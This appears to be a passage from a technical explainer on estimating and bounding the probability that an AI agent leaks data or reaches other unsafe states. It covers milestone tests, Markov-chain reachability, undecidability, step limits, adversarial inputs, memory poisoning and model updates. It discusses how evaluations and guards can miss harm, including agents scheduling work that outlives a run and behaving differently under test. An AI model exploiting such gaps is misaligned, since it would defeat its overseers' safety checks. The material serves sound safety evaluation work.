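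In the second case, the evaluator has run forty tests to certify ten attempts. An agent that saves files and notes between attempts is probably closer to this case. The larger figure is therefore safe to use only if failures erase everything. The record comes from 2024 tests of Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra and is not evidence about current agents.

Both figures assume that the agent must pass every milestone in order. They also assume that, whatever happened earlier in the run, the agent's chance of passing the next milestone is no higher than in the tests. But an agent that reaches the third milestone by itself may have learned something on the way that an agent placed there by the evaluator doesn't know.

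A limit on the average chance isn't enough, because successes can share a cause. Suppose that in 1% of deployments the agent has a password that gets it past every milestone, and that in the rest it always fails. Tests that each start from a fresh deployment would show a 1% success rate at each milestone. For two milestones and two attempts, multiplying the rates gives a risk of 1 in 10,000, but the true risk is 1 in 100. A shared cause makes harm that needs several successes more likely than if the outcomes were independent, but it makes a violation in at least one of many runs less likely.

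Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Højmark and colleagues that estimates based on milestones can understate how often agents complete the whole task. An evaluator can check for this by comparing the success rate of agents that continue from milestones they reached themselves with that of agents started from prepared states.

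## What unbounded states, open-ended runs and changing environments rule out

Most of the calculations so far assume a manageable set of states, runs that end and probabilities that stay fixed. But a deployed agent can have too many possible histories to list, it may run indefinitely, and its users, tools and underlying model change. Each of these problems rules out some claims about the probability of reaching an unsafe state, though an evaluator can often still support a narrower claim.

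### How many histories an agent can have

Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, show that a language model with a vocabulary of $T$ tokens and a context of $K$ tokens is equivalent to a Markov chain with about $T^K$ states. For a vocabulary of 100,000 and a context of 100,000 tokens, that is

$$100{,}000^{100{,}000} = 10^{500{,}000}.$$

Nearly all of these histories are gibberish. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) proposes counting only the $b$ tokens that could plausibly come next at each point, which leaves about $Tb^{K-1}$ histories. With $b = 10$, that is still about $10^{100{,}000}$.

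There are too many states to list, but sampling is still possible. *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2015) compares sampling to an opinion poll, whose precision depends on the number of people asked rather than the size of the population.

An agent that can save files and read them later isn't limited to its context. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, points out that a deterministic model with a bounded input is only a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. He connected an existing model, Flan-U-PaLM 540B, to a memory it could read and write. With suitable prompts and no change to its weights, the model could simulate a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally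 Universal* (2024) shows that a model doesn't need the external memory if it can keep writing text without limit.

### Why no program can check every agent

An agent that can run any program inherits a famous limit on what anyone can predict about programs:

1. Suppose a checker could read a full description of any agent and always say correctly whether the agent will ever reach an unsafe state.
2. Take any program, and build an agent that runs it in a sealed sandbox. If the program ever finishes, the agent emails a confidential file to an outside address. It does nothing else.
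3. This agent reaches an unsafe state exactly when the program finishes, so the checker could also tell us whether any given program finishes.
4. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this is impossible. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that asks the checker about itself and then does the opposite.

Approximating the probability doesn't avoid the problem. The agent's probability of a leak is 1 if the program finishes and 0 if it doesn't, so a method that always came within 0.4 of the right value would solve the halting problem.

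*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) concludes that, for a language model connected to a computer, nobody can decide, certify or enforce safety after the fact. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorization in agents, goes further and claims that undecidability makes it impossible to quantify risk in advance.

The claim in *SoK* is too strong. Turing's result shows that no single method can work for every agent with unlimited time and memory. An evaluator can still estimate the chance that a particular agent leaks data within 50 steps, given repeated runs and a reliable way to label them. Many individual programs are also easy to analyze. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) found that leading reasoning models came close to specialized analysis tools at predicting whether test programs would finish, but were much worse at producing valid proofs.

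A real computer has limited storage, so strictly speaking the theorem doesn't apply to it. In principle, an evaluator could follow a deterministic program until it finished or repeated an earlier state. But a computer has so many possible states that this could take longer than the age of the universe.

A guard can also enforce many rules. To stop unapproved emails, it only has to check the log for an approval, not predict what the agent will do later. The difficulty returns when a rule depends on what a program will do, as in "never run code that would eventually delete the backup". *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) states that no guard can enforce an undecidable policy exactly, and recommends writing such policies on the assumption that the guard will make errors. A cautious guard could block all code that it can't prove harmless, but it would then block some harmless code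 too, perhaps including the script that restores the backup.

### Infinite chains that still give an answer

For some infinite Markov chains, a program can calculate the reachability probability to any desired precision. Abdulla, Ben Henda and Mayr (2007) identify a large class of these chains in *Decisive Markov Chains*. A chain is decisive for a set of unsafe states if, with probability 1, a run eventually reaches either an unsafe state or a state from which no unsafe state is reachable, which is true of every finite chain.

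The algorithm explores the tree of possible runs one level at a time and keeps two totals:

- "Yes" is the total probability of the paths that have reached an unsafe state.
- "No" is the total probability of the paths that can no longer reach one.

The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is always between Yes and 1 − No. In a decisive chain, the sum of Yes and No approaches 1, so the program can run until the range is as narrow as the evaluator wants.

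This can fail for a trading agent that starts with one dollar and, at each step, gains a dollar with probability 0.6 or loses one with probability 0.4. The unsafe state is bankruptcy, which the agent reaches with probability 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. In the remaining third of runs it never goes bankrupt, but a long enough losing streak could still bankrupt it from any balance. No therefore stays at zero while Yes approaches two thirds, and the range never becomes narrower than a third. If the chance of a gain were 0.5 or less, bankruptcy would be certain and the chain would be decisive.

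Resets are one way to make a chain decisive. Abdulla and colleagues prove that a chain is decisive if it has a finite attractor, a finite set of states that a run reaches with probability 1 from any state. If every task ends and software then erases the agent's memory and restores its environment, the reset state is an attractor.

Over an endless series of tasks, any fixed nonzero risk per task makes a violation certain, so the useful figure for an agent with resets is the probability of a violation per task or per month.

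*Beyond Decisiveness of Infinite Markov Chains* (2024) notes that a program must also be able to tell whether an unsafe state is still reachable. For an agent that can run any code with unlimited memory, this is again Turing's problem. The requirement is easier to meet when the unlimited part of the system is simple, such as a counter or a queue that sometimes loses messages. It is also met for Turing machines whose memory changes at random, provided that the control state alone determines whether the machine is unsafe. Agent memory is usually reliable, so this last result helps little in practice.

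### Abstractions that err on the safe side

An evaluator who can't list every state can merge them into summary states. In the section on learned chains, merging the email agent's states made some answers too low because the merged state used average probabilities. A cautious version would use the worst case instead, letting an imaginary opponent decide at each step whether the merged state behaves like S, in which the agent has read nothing confidential, or like D, in which it has.

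| Question | Original chain | Merged, average | Merged, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak within five steps, from the start | 5.2% | 7.0% | 13.9% |
| Leak at any time, from the start | 11.1% | 11.1% | 16.7% |
| Leak at any time, after reading confidential data | 16.7% | 11.1% | 16.7% |

The worst-case figures are sometimes far too high but never too low, so an agent that meets a safety limit in this model also meets it in the original.

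The hard part is finding a worst case that covers every detailed state. Here we know that the chance of a leak is at most 5% per step. For a real language model, logs cannot establish such a limit, because a context missing from them might make a leak almost certain. Without further knowledge, the evaluator has to assume that the model may take any action its software allows.

The method is therefore most useful when the software itself prevents the unsafe action. Suppose the software removes every tool for sending data outside as soon as the agent reads something confidential. The move from D to U then has probability zero, whatever the context contains, and so does an eventual leak. This conclusion requires no assumptions about the language model, but the software must recognize confidential data and block every way to send it outside.

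A list of permitted tools isn't enough if the tools are dangerous in combination. *SoK* gives the example of an agent with permission to read email, which could use that permission to summarize meeting notes or to extract password reset links. The software has to block the route from the sensitive data to the harmful action, even if each tool on that route has legitimate uses.

### What a step limit hides

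Suppose two agents behave identically for 1,000 steps, then one finishes safely and the other deletes a production database. An evaluator who stops every run after 1,000 steps can't tell them apart, even after a million runs. But the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state, `P=?[F unsafe]`, is 0 for the first agent and 1 for the second. Truncated runs that reach no unsafe state therefore can't, on their own, show that this probability is below 1.

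The missing information is how many runs were still going when the evaluator stopped them. If a run ever becomes unsafe, then at step $N$ it has either already done so or is still running safely. It follows that

$$P(\text{ever unsafe}) \le P(\text{unsafe within } N) + P(\text{still running safely at } N).$$

For the email agent, the table of moves gives these values, each rounded separately:

| Steps allowed | Leaked | Still running safely | Upper limit on an eventual leak |
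|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.24% | 40.82% | 46.06% |
| 10 | 9.45% | 10.90% | 20.35% |
| 20 | 11.03% | 0.54% | 11.56% |
| 30 | 11.11% | 0.02% | 11.13% |

With a limit of 20 steps, about 0.5% of runs are unfinished, so the probability of an eventual leak is between 11.0% and 11.6%. The exact value is 11.1%. This is the same calculation as for Yes and No, with safe endings counted as No.

The same rule works with sampled runs. The evaluator counts every unfinished run as unsafe and calculates an ordinary upper confidence limit. If 3,000 runs all finish without a violation, the one-sided 95% limit is 0.10%. If three of them are instead unfinished at the step limit, the confidence limit rises to about 0.26%, even though no violation has occurred.

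A run has ended safely only if nothing the agent started can still cause harm. If the agent schedules a script for midnight and then reports that it is done, the run continues until the script finishes. The rule is also not useful for an agent that never stops, such as a permanent mailbox assistant, because the share of runs still going stays at 100% until a violation happens.

Both problems have practical solutions. The software can end every run at step $N$, cancel anything the agent has scheduled and withdraw its permissions. Tests with the same limit then cover the whole run. For a permanent assistant, the evaluator can choose a period that matters to the user, such as a day or a month, and state the risk for that period. According to Dantas and colleagues, existing guarantees from runtime monitoring also cover only single steps or short horizons.

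### Methods that do without a step limit

Some statistical methods can estimate the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state without a fixed step limit, but they require other information about the system. *On Statistical Model Checking of Stochastic Systems* (Sen, Viswanathan and Agha, 2005) proposed stopping each simulated run at random, with a small probability $s$ at every step, so that a finite run of any length has some chance of appearing in the sample.

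The method assumes that the number of states $n$ is finite. It also assumes that the probability of eventually reaching the target is, from every state, either zero or greater than

$$\frac{\delta}{(1-s)^n},$$

where $\delta$ is a small number that the evaluator chooses. With the settings that Sen and colleagues typically used, $\delta=0.01$ and $s=0.1$, this threshold is about 3% for ten states. At 44 states it exceeds 100%, so no state with any chance of reaching the target could meet the condition. A smaller $s$ lowers the threshold but makes the simulated runs longer. Legay and Delahaye describe the method as extremely slow, and Daca and colleagues report that He, Jennings and colleagues (2010), in *A bounded statistical approach for model checking of unbounded until properties*, found it to be incorrect.

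In *Statistical verification of probabilistic properties with unbounded until*, Younes, Clarke and Zuliani describe two alternatives. One uses the map of possible moves to find which states can still reach the target. The other also stops runs at random, but its guarantee depends on the chain's second-largest eigenvalue, which reflects how quickly the chain settles into its long-run behavior. Daca and colleagues point out that finding this eigenvalue is as hard as solving the original problem.

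Daca and colleagues' method requires only the smallest transition probability in the chain, $p_{\min}$, or a lower bound on it. In their example, a run either reaches the target or starts moving back and forth between two other states, *t* and *u*. The probability of reaching the target appears to be 0.5. But if *u* had a very rare exit to the target, every run moving between *t* and *u* would eventually take it, and the true probability would be 1.

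If every possible move has a probability of at least $p_{\min}$, the chance of missing such an exit on $k$ visits is at most

$$(1-p_{\min})^k.$$

For $p_{\min}=0.01$ and 500 visits to each state, this is 0.7%. The evaluator can then stop the run and conclude with more than 99% confidence that it would never have left these two states. An earlier method needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of states.

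This doesn't carry over well to a language-model agent. If the state includes the full context, an agent that keeps adding to its context never visits the same state twice. The smallest probability, $p_{\min}$, is also a problem, because a model gives tiny probabilities to a huge number of tokens. If $p_{\min}$ were one in a billion, the evaluator would need about 4.6 billion visits to each state for 99% confidence. Merging contexts into summary states would produce repeat visits, but the guarantee would then apply to the summary chain and not to the agent.

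The method is more realistic for an agent that sees only a short status form, like the refund agent with 120 states. The evaluator must still know the agent's smallest probability, but can make this easier by giving the agent a fixed menu of actions and setting a minimum probability for any action it may take.

### Average users and worst-case attackers

Both exact calculation and sampling need something to settle the choices that users and attackers make. Let $p(a)$ be the probability of a violation if an outsider makes choice $a$, and let $w(a)$ be how often ordinary users make that choice. An average-case limit and a worst-case limit of 1% are then two different claims:

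$$\sum_a w(a)\,p(a) \le 0.01 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_a p(a) \le 0.01.$$

Suppose an email can be worded in 1,000 equally common ways, one of which always causes a leak while the others never do. The average risk is then 0.1%. An evaluator who tests 299 random emails has a 74% chance of seeing no leaks. If none leak, the evaluator would correctly conclude that the average risk is below 1%, even though an attacker who finds the dangerous wording succeeds every time.

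To show that no wording has a risk above 1%, the evaluator has to test each one separately. Because one of the 1,000 tests could pass by luck, 95% confidence across all of them requires 986 clean runs per wording, or 986,000 in total. If the attacker can send five emails in a row, there are $10^{15}$ possible sequences. If the attacker can write free text, there is no complete list of wordings to test.

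Legay and Delahaye warn that simulation can't verify a system that combines chance with open choices, because it can't distinguish the probability distributions that those choices produce. Ashok and colleagues extended statistical model checking to such systems, including two-player games. Their method works only if the evaluator can choose the adversary's actions or the adversary plays fairly during the test. Otherwise, the adversary could hold back its best strategy during the test, and the evaluator would never see its effects.

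A successful attack in a test gives a lower bound on the worst case, but a failed attack gives no upper bound, because a different attacker might succeed. The evaluator can still bound the success rate of a particular attack program with a fixed budget, such as 100 attempts. A bound for all attackers usually has to come from restrictions on the agent's tools, which hold however an attack is worded.

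Users can also change the average risk without meaning any harm. Suppose refunds carry a 2% risk, other tasks carry none, and refunds make up 1% of the work. The average risk is 0.02%. If customers discover that the agent grants refunds easily and refunds grow to 5% of the work, the average rises to 0.1%, although the agent hasn't changed. An evaluator who has recorded the risk separately for each kind of task can calculate the new average without further testing, as long as the requests within each kind stay similar.

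### When the agent or its surroundings change

A provider may update the model, or a company may rewrite the prompt or add a tool. Each change creates a new deployment configuration with its own probability of a violation. Suppose an evaluator collects 2,996 clean runs and then learns that the provider updated the model halfway through. Only the last 1,498 runs are direct evidence about the current version. They can rule out a violation rate of 1 in 500 or higher, while all 2,996 runs on one version would have ruled out a rate of 1 in 1,000 or higher.

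When violation probabilities are small, testing an updated agent is more reliable than arguing that it resembles the old version. If an update changes the probability of any set of possible next steps by at most $\eta$, whatever has happened so far, then it changes the probability of a violation within $h$ steps by at most $h\eta$. With $\eta$ at 0.01 percentage points and $h$ at 50, this bound still allows the violation rate to rise by 0.5 points, five times a limit of 1 in 1,000. The evaluator also can't measure $\eta$ for every possible history.

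Adding a tool can create a new route to an unsafe state. An agent that can read confidential files but can't contact the outside world can't email them to anyone. If the company later adds a web browser, a clean record from before the change isn't evidence that the agent won't leak files through web forms, because such leaks were impossible in those runs.

Shared memory can change the risk without any update. Suppose each run has a 0.1% chance of saving a harmful instruction to memory. The instruction does nothing in that run, but it causes a leak in half of all later runs. If the evaluator clears the memory before every test run, no test will ever contain a leak. The results over 1,000 runs in actual use would be very different:

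| When the company clears the memory | Average number of leaks in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|
| Before every run | 0 |
| After every 10 runs | about 2 |
| Never | about 184 |

If the company never clears the memory, all 1,000 runs count as one independent observation, and the evaluator needs many separate copies of the deployment to estimate its risk. Clearing it takes less testing, if the agent can work without the memory. The evaluator could also count the harmful instruction itself as a violation, so that tests of single runs can detect it.

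An agent's behavior under test may also differ from its behavior in use.

A company can limit the effect of these changes by fixing the model version, recording the full configuration with each safety result and repeating the tests whenever the configuration changes. Testing each monthly update with 2,995 complex runs at $5 to $15 each would cost roughly $180,000 to $540,000 a year. Restrictions in the software can reduce that cost, because a rule that removes the email tool after the agent reads confidential data works the same way for every version of the model. The company still has to recheck the rule whenever it adds another way to send data.
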